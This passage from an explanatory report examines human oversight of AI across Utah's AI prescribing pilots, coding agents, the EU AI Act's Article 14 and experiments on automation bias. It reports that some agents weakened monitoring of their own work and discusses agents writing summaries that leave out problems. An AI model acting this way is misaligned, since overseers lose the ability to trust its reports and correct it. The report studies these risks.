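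A third proposal is to hide the AI's advice until the doctor has made a first judgement. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance, but it has not clearly improved diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. The dermatologists and the pathology experts also judged first, and some still gave up right answers. The better reason for the rule may be Bainbridge's, that a doctor who has to commit to her own judgement keeps practising diagnosis. That benefit would show only over years, so a single-session trial cannot measure it.

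Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators, though she added that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen. The Polish centres came close to the first suggestion without intending to, because doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI after it arrived. Detection in those examinations still fell, so either regular practice did not protect the doctors or the fall had a cause other than lack of practice.

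### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these trials by planning for doctors to leave the decision. On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments there with AI, under an agreement that sets aside the state's usual requirement for a licensed prescriber. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI rates the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The review by doctors then thins out in stages, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes by number of patients:

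| Patients | What the doctor reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it has gone out |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

Before the company can move on, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires it to reach the required number, with doctors and the AI agreeing in at least 95% of cases and no failure to stop where the rules demand it. The AI may not treat certain patients, including those who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. Any patient can ask for a doctor at any hour, free of charge.

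By Demirer and colleagues' definition, the first stage is augmentation, because a person checks what the AI produced, and the later stages are automation. In the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. By the last stage, every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, but nine in ten go out without a doctor looking at them. The sample she does review can reveal a problem with the system, but it does little for a patient who has just received the wrong cream.

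The rarer the important errors are, the less the early stages justify the later ones. If the AI made a serious mistake once in 1,000 patients, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 500 included none. Automation bias also weakens the 95% test. If the doctors see the AI's choice before making their own, they will agree with it more often, and the company may pass partly because its reviewers are deferring to the AI. Asking the doctors to choose a treatment first would make the test more informative, whether or not it improved accuracy.

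Acne is a sensible place to try this because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicine about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma instead of basic acne. Bainbridge described this division of labour, in which people keep the hard cases. It may leave young dermatologists with fewer routine cases to learn from, though one acne app is unlikely to make much difference. Fadul also hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control, where a mistake would matter more.

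John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argues that AI should not practise medicine by itself and doubts that it can meet the standard required of doctors. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained in May that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. Utah's officials would probably accept that description, because they plan to make review episodic. They argue that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices, and that a supervised trial is the way to find out whether AI can help.

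An earlier pilot suggests that outside pressure can slow the move from one phase to the next. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written, for 192 drugs according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it and in April urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state refused, but it removed two drugs and made the terms stricter. Doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with no serious safety incidents reported and no robust evidence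 of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

Utah has also planned how to return work to people, which few employers do when they automate. The state can end an agreement at any time, and a severe adverse event returns a care pilot such as Nolla's to full review by doctors. A company that had been checking one prescription in ten would immediately have ten times as many to review. If it no longer had enough doctors, it would have to stop prescribing until it found more. Patients can wait for an acne cream, but many of Doctronic's patients take drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes and cannot safely go without them for long.

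## Programmers and coding agents

Utah's officials set conditions that an AI system must meet before doctors can stop reviewing every prescription. Programmers have handed over their work in similar stages since 2021, but each team, and sometimes each programmer, has decided when to stop checking. Programming most directly tests the assumption that people can judge a machine's output, because coding agents now write far more than anyone can read. People also use agents most for programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public developer interface, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

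### One change to a theatre's website

Suppose a theatre wants customers to be able to return tickets on its website until 24 hours before a performance. This request leaves many small decisions open. Someone has to decide whether the booking fee is refundable, what happens to a group discount when one of four friends drops out, and whether the website puts the seat back on sale before or after the bank confirms the refund. If it releases the seat first and the refund then fails, the customer has lost both the seat and the money.

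In 2021 GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. A programmer working on the refunds would have started the code herself and accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. The tool might have suggested refunding the full price, including the fee, but she would have seen that line while she was thinking about that part of the code.

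By 2023 a programmer could describe a website's refund rules to a chatbot and paste the code it wrote into the site. The chatbot made several small decisions at once, including some she had not thought to mention, and she had to read perhaps forty lines to find them. She still ran the code herself, so she was likely to notice if it failed.

Agents changed this in 2025. An agent could find the relevant files, edit them, run the website's tests and fix its own mistakes, asking her permission along the way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to climb when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

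At the end of 2026 the programmer can assign the whole job in a sentence or two, start several other jobs, and come back to a pull request, a proposed change that people can examine before merging it into the code. It might alter a dozen files and come with a tidy summary and a list of passing tests. The agent has chosen when to release the seat, and its summary may not mention that choice.

| The programmer's part | Who sets the goal | Who makes the small decisions | Who checks |
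|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts suggested lines (from 2021) | Theatre and programmer | Programmer, line by line | Programmer, then often a colleague |
| Directs an assistant (from about 2023) | Theatre and programmer | Programmer and chatbot | Programmer, who reads and runs the code |
| Supervises an agent (from 2025) | Theatre and programmer | Mostly the agent | Programmer, with tests that the agent runs |
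| Assigns whole tasks (2026) | Theatre and programmer | Agent, unless it asks | Tests, often an AI reviewer, and the programmer as far as she reads |

The dates are approximate, and many programmers still work in all four ways in the same week. The theatre and the programmer set the goal in all four. But the agent has taken over much of what Engelbart called the executive process, and with it many choices that determine what the goal means in practice.

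### What the code shares measure

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing or state how much of the code is used without human changes.

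Estimates of the share of code written by AI can vary greatly depending on what is counted. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When news articles later reported that his company had reached that level, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim and put the share of merged lines nearer 50%. Other companies' figures are also hard to compare. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists shares from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at the financial company Chime, and warns that some cover new code, others code that customers already use, and others any work that AI assisted.

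Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, states that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Staff handed 7.5% of pull requests over completely to AI in April and 11.9% in September, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article about the report. A person checked every change before release.

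The two percentages can both be large because one counts code and the other counts changes in which a person took part. Suppose the theatre's refund feature takes 200 lines. The agent writes all of them, and the programmer then rewrites five so that the seat stays reserved until the bank confirms. AI wrote 97.5% of the final code, but the change still needed a person, and her five lines prevented the worst failure. The statistics would be the same if she had only corrected the spelling in five lines of an error message.

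The share of code written by AI therefore shows who did the typing, but little about who was in charge. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. He was still running the product. By Anthropic's own measure, which comes closer to showing who directs the work, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That is far below the 90% figure for code, but letting Claude lead a quarter of the work gives up much more control than letting it type nearly all the code.

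OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division, in which people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents wrote. This is some evidence that people kept the large decisions in 2026, although a researcher can let an agent's results steer her without asking it for a plan.

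The volume of code is a better guide to control than the share is, because people can check only so much. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic averaged more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. If a colleague needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily output in 2024, she would now need over 22 hours at the same pace. Some of the extra code is probably tests, or tools that are used once and deleted, which nobody has to read closely. Even so, engineers at Anthropic cannot be reading most of the code the way they did two years earlier.

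### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. People approve about 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of the requests may be harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that people are careless. It also doesn't show whether the 7% they refuse include the dangerous ones, which is what matters, as with the reviewer in the chess section.

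Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

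This reading is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, they stepped in to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, though nobody knows how often they should have.

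Agents also stop on their own, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This would work well for the theatre if the agent asked when to release the seat. But the programmer's control over small decisions then depends on the agent recognising which ones matter to her. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

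People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared irreversible, but in a sample of almost a million that is about 8,000 actions. Claude did the classifying in this study, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, and the data end in early 2026, before the large rise in agents' output.

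Better agents need less help, so a fall in human interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People were still contributing to longer tasks well into 2026. OpenAI found that when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in over half of them.

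### The workload of review

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They drafted 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. The figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months, and the number of people able to review them certainly did not grow as fast.

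Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, describes from inside a team how software got much faster to write and the delay moved to reviewing and integrating it. She learned this from an enormous pull request of her own, which contained days of work on a single large feature. Google says that engineers approve all of its AI-generated code, which was 75% of its new code in April 2026 according to NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Reveals AI Now Generates 75% Of Google's New Code*. However, an engineer may approve code after reading it for an afternoon or after only glancing at the summary.

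Watching agents while they work is no easier. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. If the researchers had spent all their time watching, they could have given each hour of an agent's work about 19 minutes of attention.

There is little direct evidence on how well people review agents' code. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs, since only bugs that got past the checks could cause incidents. To compare human and AI reviewers fairly, Anthropic would also need to count the bugs that people caught and the AI would have missed.

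### Learning and speed

A reviewer needs to know how code fails, and programmers have mostly learned this by writing code that failed. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an Anthropic experiment that tested whether people still learn when AI helps. They gave 52 developers, most of them junior, short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, and the assisted group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The assisted group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

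The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is unfortunate because a person who reviews an agent's work mostly has to find faults. Participants who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug their code scored lowest, at about 24%, and those who let it write everything scored about 39%. Those who asked it to explain ideas did about as well as people who had no help. The researchers did not choose how participants used the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher simply because they were keener to learn. The experiment also lasted one session and used a chat assistant. A programmer who assigns a whole task to an agent sees even less of the work and would presumably learn less, but the experiment did not test that.

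Programmers have misjudged how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. This result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. METR repeated the work with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI, but that its estimate was unreliable.

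The reason for the distrust bears on whether people can take work back from AI. Developers increasingly declined to take part, or withheld tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. They were skilled, still able to do the work by hand, and paid to do so. A year of better tools had made working without AI so unattractive that the experiment's results were unreliable.

The finding about self-assessment has held up better than the finding of a slowdown. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the company's newest model had raised their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and cites METR's research as a reason. People who misjudge how fast they work may also misjudge how carefully they review, in which case a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review is sound.

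### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies design agents undermines the oversight they depend on.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to judge an agent's actions as it works. Developers build an agent to handle situations they haven't listed, so they cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. Reading the finished result is not enough either, because AI systems make errors that such reading does not reveal. In practice, the user has to judge the agent's actions while also trying to get a job done. She answers one permission request after another until she stops paying close attention, a state the researchers call approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and code faster than she can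 follow.

Programmers who no longer write the code get less practice in the judgement they need to review it, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. They fill the gap with shortcuts, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies in developers who use software agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe two from research on experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a great deal of time, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when nobody wrote a test that would catch the error.

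The most original part of the argument is a feedback loop between people's approval and agents' training. Companies often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Imagine two summaries of the refund feature. In the first, the agent writes that refunds work and all 38 tests pass. In the second, it adds that the seat goes back on sale before the bank confirms, and that nobody has tested group discounts. A tired programmer approves the first at once but has to think about the second. If approval counts as success, training favours the first kind of summary, even if nobody intends it to, and the next reviewer's job becomes harder still.

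Some parts of the argument have more support than others. Approval fatigue is well documented, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits the claim about skills. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting decline comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from programmers' own accounts of boredom and distance from their code. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it. Whether it happens depends on how much weight developers give to raw approvals, and the loop would be weaker if developers also measured whether the code worked.

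Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. To the first, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. Anthropic's data partly support the objection, since experienced users found another way to supervise agents. It is less clear that this way will still work when an agent runs for a day instead of forty minutes.

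Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that the same tired person has to read the explanations, which can be wrong or make her trust the agent too much. An interface also can't fix an employer's decision to pay for volume.

Another objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably have the right goals. The paper argues that nobody has shown how to do this, and that training on human preferences cannot be the answer if the people expressing them no longer check the AI's work. It adds that companies increasingly train AI on feedback from other AI, which further weakens human correction. However, an AI grader does not get tired, so it could break the loop the paper warns about, though it would also remove people from another part of the process where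 they had a say.

### What employers could change

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies to the companies that build agents and the employers who use them. A programmer could write down her own view, for instance on what should happen to the seat if a refund fails, before she sees the agent's. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it whole, instead of asking for approval at every step. Employers could rotate people between work with and without AI, and make sure that whoever approves a finished feature isn't the person who benefits from it.

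Planting mistakes seems to be the most informative of these ideas. An employer slips known mistakes into an agent's work and counts how many the reviewer catches. If she finds 28 out of 40, she catches about 70%, give or take 14 points. This estimates *r*, the share of mistakes that a reviewer repairs, which employers otherwise almost never know. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than an agent's real ones, which would make the estimate too high. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate staff rather than to give them breaks.

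The larger obstacle is that few people want these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A team that rotates its programmers and makes them commit to a view first will merge fewer changes this month than a rival that does neither. The benefit is that the team avoids a fault, or that someone still has a skill in two years.

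### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Many programmers would answer that software safety never depended on reading every line. Compilers translate code into processor instructions that almost nobody reads. People trust a compiler because its job is exactly defined and millions of others have used it. On this view, programmers should build better checks around the code agents write instead of trying to read it.

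Tests are the most familiar of these. A test could buy a ticket, return it 25 hours before the performance, and fail unless the money is refunded. It runs in a fraction of a second and can be rerun any number of times. But it covers only the cases someone thought of, and the agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If the agent has taken "24 hours before" to mean "by midnight the day before", it will probably build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass.

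A machine-checked proof covers every case. Someone states a property in exact terms, for example that the website never sells one seat to two people, and writes a proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker checks each step. The programmer has to read the statement and trust the checker, but she doesn't have to read the code or the proof, even if an agent wrote both. Such proofs used to be too laborious for most software, but AI models have become good at writing them, so this reply is stronger now than a few years ago.

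People still have to state the right property to prove. A proof that no refund exceeds the price paid doesn't settle whether the theatre should return the booking fee. It also doesn't show whether the page confuses older customers into returning the wrong tickets, which nobody can state as a theorem. Proofs suit faults that people can define in advance, such as crashes, leaked data and double bookings. They are least helpful with the small decisions that the agent made without asking.

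AI reviewers can look for any kind of problem, including ones nobody specified in advance. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent probably misses many of the same mistakes, much as two radiologists may if they share an AI. It should help to use a reviewer built on another developer's model, and to give it the theatre's original request instead of the agent's summary of what it did.

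### Checking through other machines

A programmer who relies on all these checks and reads almost no code can still be in control. She decides what the refund feature is for, which properties it must have, and which failures should stop its release. She can plant a few errors to see whether the checks catch them. She may well have more control than a colleague who scrolls through 4,000 lines of code and approves them.

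Programmers' control over coding agents depends on conditions that are easy to lose. The agent must not be able to change the checks it has to pass. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. If the same agent writes the code, the tests and the summary, the programmer has one source of information that looks like three. Someone must also be able to settle disagreements between machines. When an AI reviewer flags a problem in code that the agent reports as correct, a person who cannot read the code can only pick the answer she finds more convincing or consult a third machine.

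She also loses a way of discovering questions that nobody has considered, and checking the agent's work doesn't restore it. If she had written the refund code herself, she would have come across the question of the group discount, realised that the theatre had never thought about it, and gone to ask. When she delegates the whole task, she hears about the question only if the agent raises it or a customer complains. People who have never programmed are in this position from the start. Some of them now direct agents through technical work, and they can judge a website by using it, but they can't judge how it handles a lost reply from a bank.

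Unlike medical treatment or a national policy, software is easy to undo. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so the theatre could remove the refund feature within minutes of discovering a fault. But removing it would not give back the seats or money that customers had already lost. Removal also gets harder as agents build the accounts, the seating plan and the monthly report on top of the feature. After a year, the theatre's two programmers would probably have to ask an agent what else removing the feature would break.

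## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

The theatre can decide for itself how closely to check its coding agent, but the European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. This requirement is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. The requirement relies on two of the five assumptions behind augmentation: that people can judge a machine's output and that they can take its decisions back.

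Companies do not have to follow Article 14 yet. The EU had planned to apply it to most of the systems it covers from August 2026, but postponed it in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcing the Act and certifying products. The rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

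### What Article 14 requires

The rule covers only "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A coding agent working on a theatre's website would normally fall outside all of them.

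Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger oversight measures. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

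The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

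The Act names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires the provider to help the overseer stay aware of the bias, and a person can know about a bias and still have it. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier made a similar criticism in 2025. They argued that system design and working conditions also cause automation bias, and questioned whether the Act should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

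Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second check adds less if it isn't independent of the first, as with two radiologists who share an AI. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where people can lose their liberty because of a false match.

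According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act.

### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 trainee manager posts. Software scores each application and shows a recruiter the top 100, but she can override the ranking and invite anyone she likes. The rule still covers this software. The European Commission's *Employment* treats such a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters keep that discretion, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*,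 a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the classification.

The provider has to show in its technical documentation how people can oversee the software and interpret its scores, and how accurate it is for particular groups of applicants. The chain must follow the provider's instructions, choose a suitable overseer and tell applicants that it uses the software. Article 14 gives the recruiter herself no duties, but the Act requires the provider and the chain to make it possible for her to oversee the software.

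| | What has to happen | How it could happen on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Designs the software so that a recruiter can understand, override and stop the ranking | Gives the same vague reasons for every score |
| Employer | Appoints an overseer with competence, training, authority and support | Offers an hour's training, and demands a written reason for each override but none for each acceptance |
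| Overseer | Monitors the ranking and steps in when it is wrong | Approves the top 100 and never opens a rejected application |

A regulator could object to everything in the last column, because none of it makes oversight effective. But the regulator would have to look beyond the records, which would show a trained recruiter, a working override button and a log of her approvals.

The recruiter's time is the main constraint. At three minutes per application, she can read the top 100 in five hours, but all 2,000 would take 100 hours, and the chain bought the software to avoid that. If she reads only the top 100, she is in the same position as the managers at JP Morgan Chase and will never notice the strong candidates who scored too low, who are the people the law most needs to protect.

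She could instead spend another five hours checking a random 100 of the 1,900 rejected applications. If the software had wrongly rejected 3% of the 1,900, her sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. Mixing the sample with shortlisted applications and hiding the scores would help, because she wouldn't know what the software had decided. Article 14 does not specifically require any of this or set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

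The stop button has a similar weakness. If the recruiter presses it, the chain still has 2,000 applications to read, and the Act does not require the chain to keep enough staff to read them. A recruiter who knows that nobody could take over is unlikely to press the button for anything less serious than a scandal.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like this can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by a machine alone, some required that officials be free to override the machine, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that the evidence suggested they can't. Some of that evidence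 came from his own experiments with Yiling Chen, published in 2019, in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair.

Green then argued that an ineffective safeguard is worse than none, because it makes a flawed system acceptable. For example, an agency that could not defend letting an algorithm refuse benefits on its own can point to the official who signs each refusal. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that oversight policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm.

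This second step depends on what the agency would have done without the policy. If it would have kept its human officials, the promise of oversight has led it to adopt a bad system. If it would have bought the algorithm anyway and run it unsupervised, even a poor overseer may catch some errors. Green wrote mainly about governments, which often need a public justification before they automate. A private company, such as a supermarket chain, probably needs less justification.

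### Cognitive surrender

New experiments support the first step of Green's argument. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

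The two researchers, from the Wharton business school, gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

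In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

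| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. That drop includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect was larger on the puzzles where they did, perhaps 27 points if having the chatbot made no difference to the others.

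Following the chatbot was also less foolish than the term "surrender" suggests. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still got about 51% right on average, more than those without it. Anyone who had used such a chatbot before also had reason to expect it to be right more often. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a superior system can be sensible. The effect on confidence is harder to defend. Confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers.

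The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people with the time limit correctly answered 12% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 20% for people without it. A recruiter who has to approve 100 applications before lunch is closer to the group with the time limit.

The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, not trained overseers doing their jobs. Still, choosing clever overseers may not be enough. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment, but test scores did not predict who followed the chatbot in the second. Trust in AI predicted who followed the advice in both experiments.

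### Do warnings, explanations or rewards help?

The doctors in the trials described earlier gave up correct judgements after receiving wrong advice, despite their training. Experiments outside medicine have tested several remedies separately.

Warning people to supervise a machine has often failed to make them intervene. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars with a partly automated car. Trent Victor and colleagues, who published the study in 2018, told drivers about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed into an object in the road while looking at it and expecting the car to deal with it.

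Training aimed at automation bias did somewhat better in a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000. It reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction from the computer, but not how often they missed a problem that the computer hadn't flagged. The recruiter faces the second problem in her hardest task, which is to notice good applicants when the software ranks them low and never draws her attention to them. The same study found that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is discouraging for the two-person rule, although Article 14 requires the two people to confirm a match separately.

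Explaining an AI's advice can increase or reduce people's over-reliance on it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school entrance questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance in a maze-solving task if they made the AI's answer much easier to check. Ease of checking probably accounts for the difference between the two results. If hiring software reports that an applicant scored low because she has never managed staff, the recruiter can check the application in seconds, but a reason such as "weak overall match" gives the recruiter nothing specific to check.

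Rewards combined with feedback are the most promising of these remedies. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this combination raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, and people also rejected fewer right answers. Under the condition worked out for chess, an overseer with these improved rates would raise accuracy if the AI were right less than about 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the unrewarded group. Both limits are upper estimates, because they assume that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, even the rewarded overseer would lower accuracy.

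People under this scheme did better on every kind of puzzle, including those without AI. When the AI gave wrong advice, they still scored about 19 points lower than they did alone, so they seem to have thought harder in general without becoming much less likely to be misled by wrong advice. Recruiters also can't get the same feedback, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

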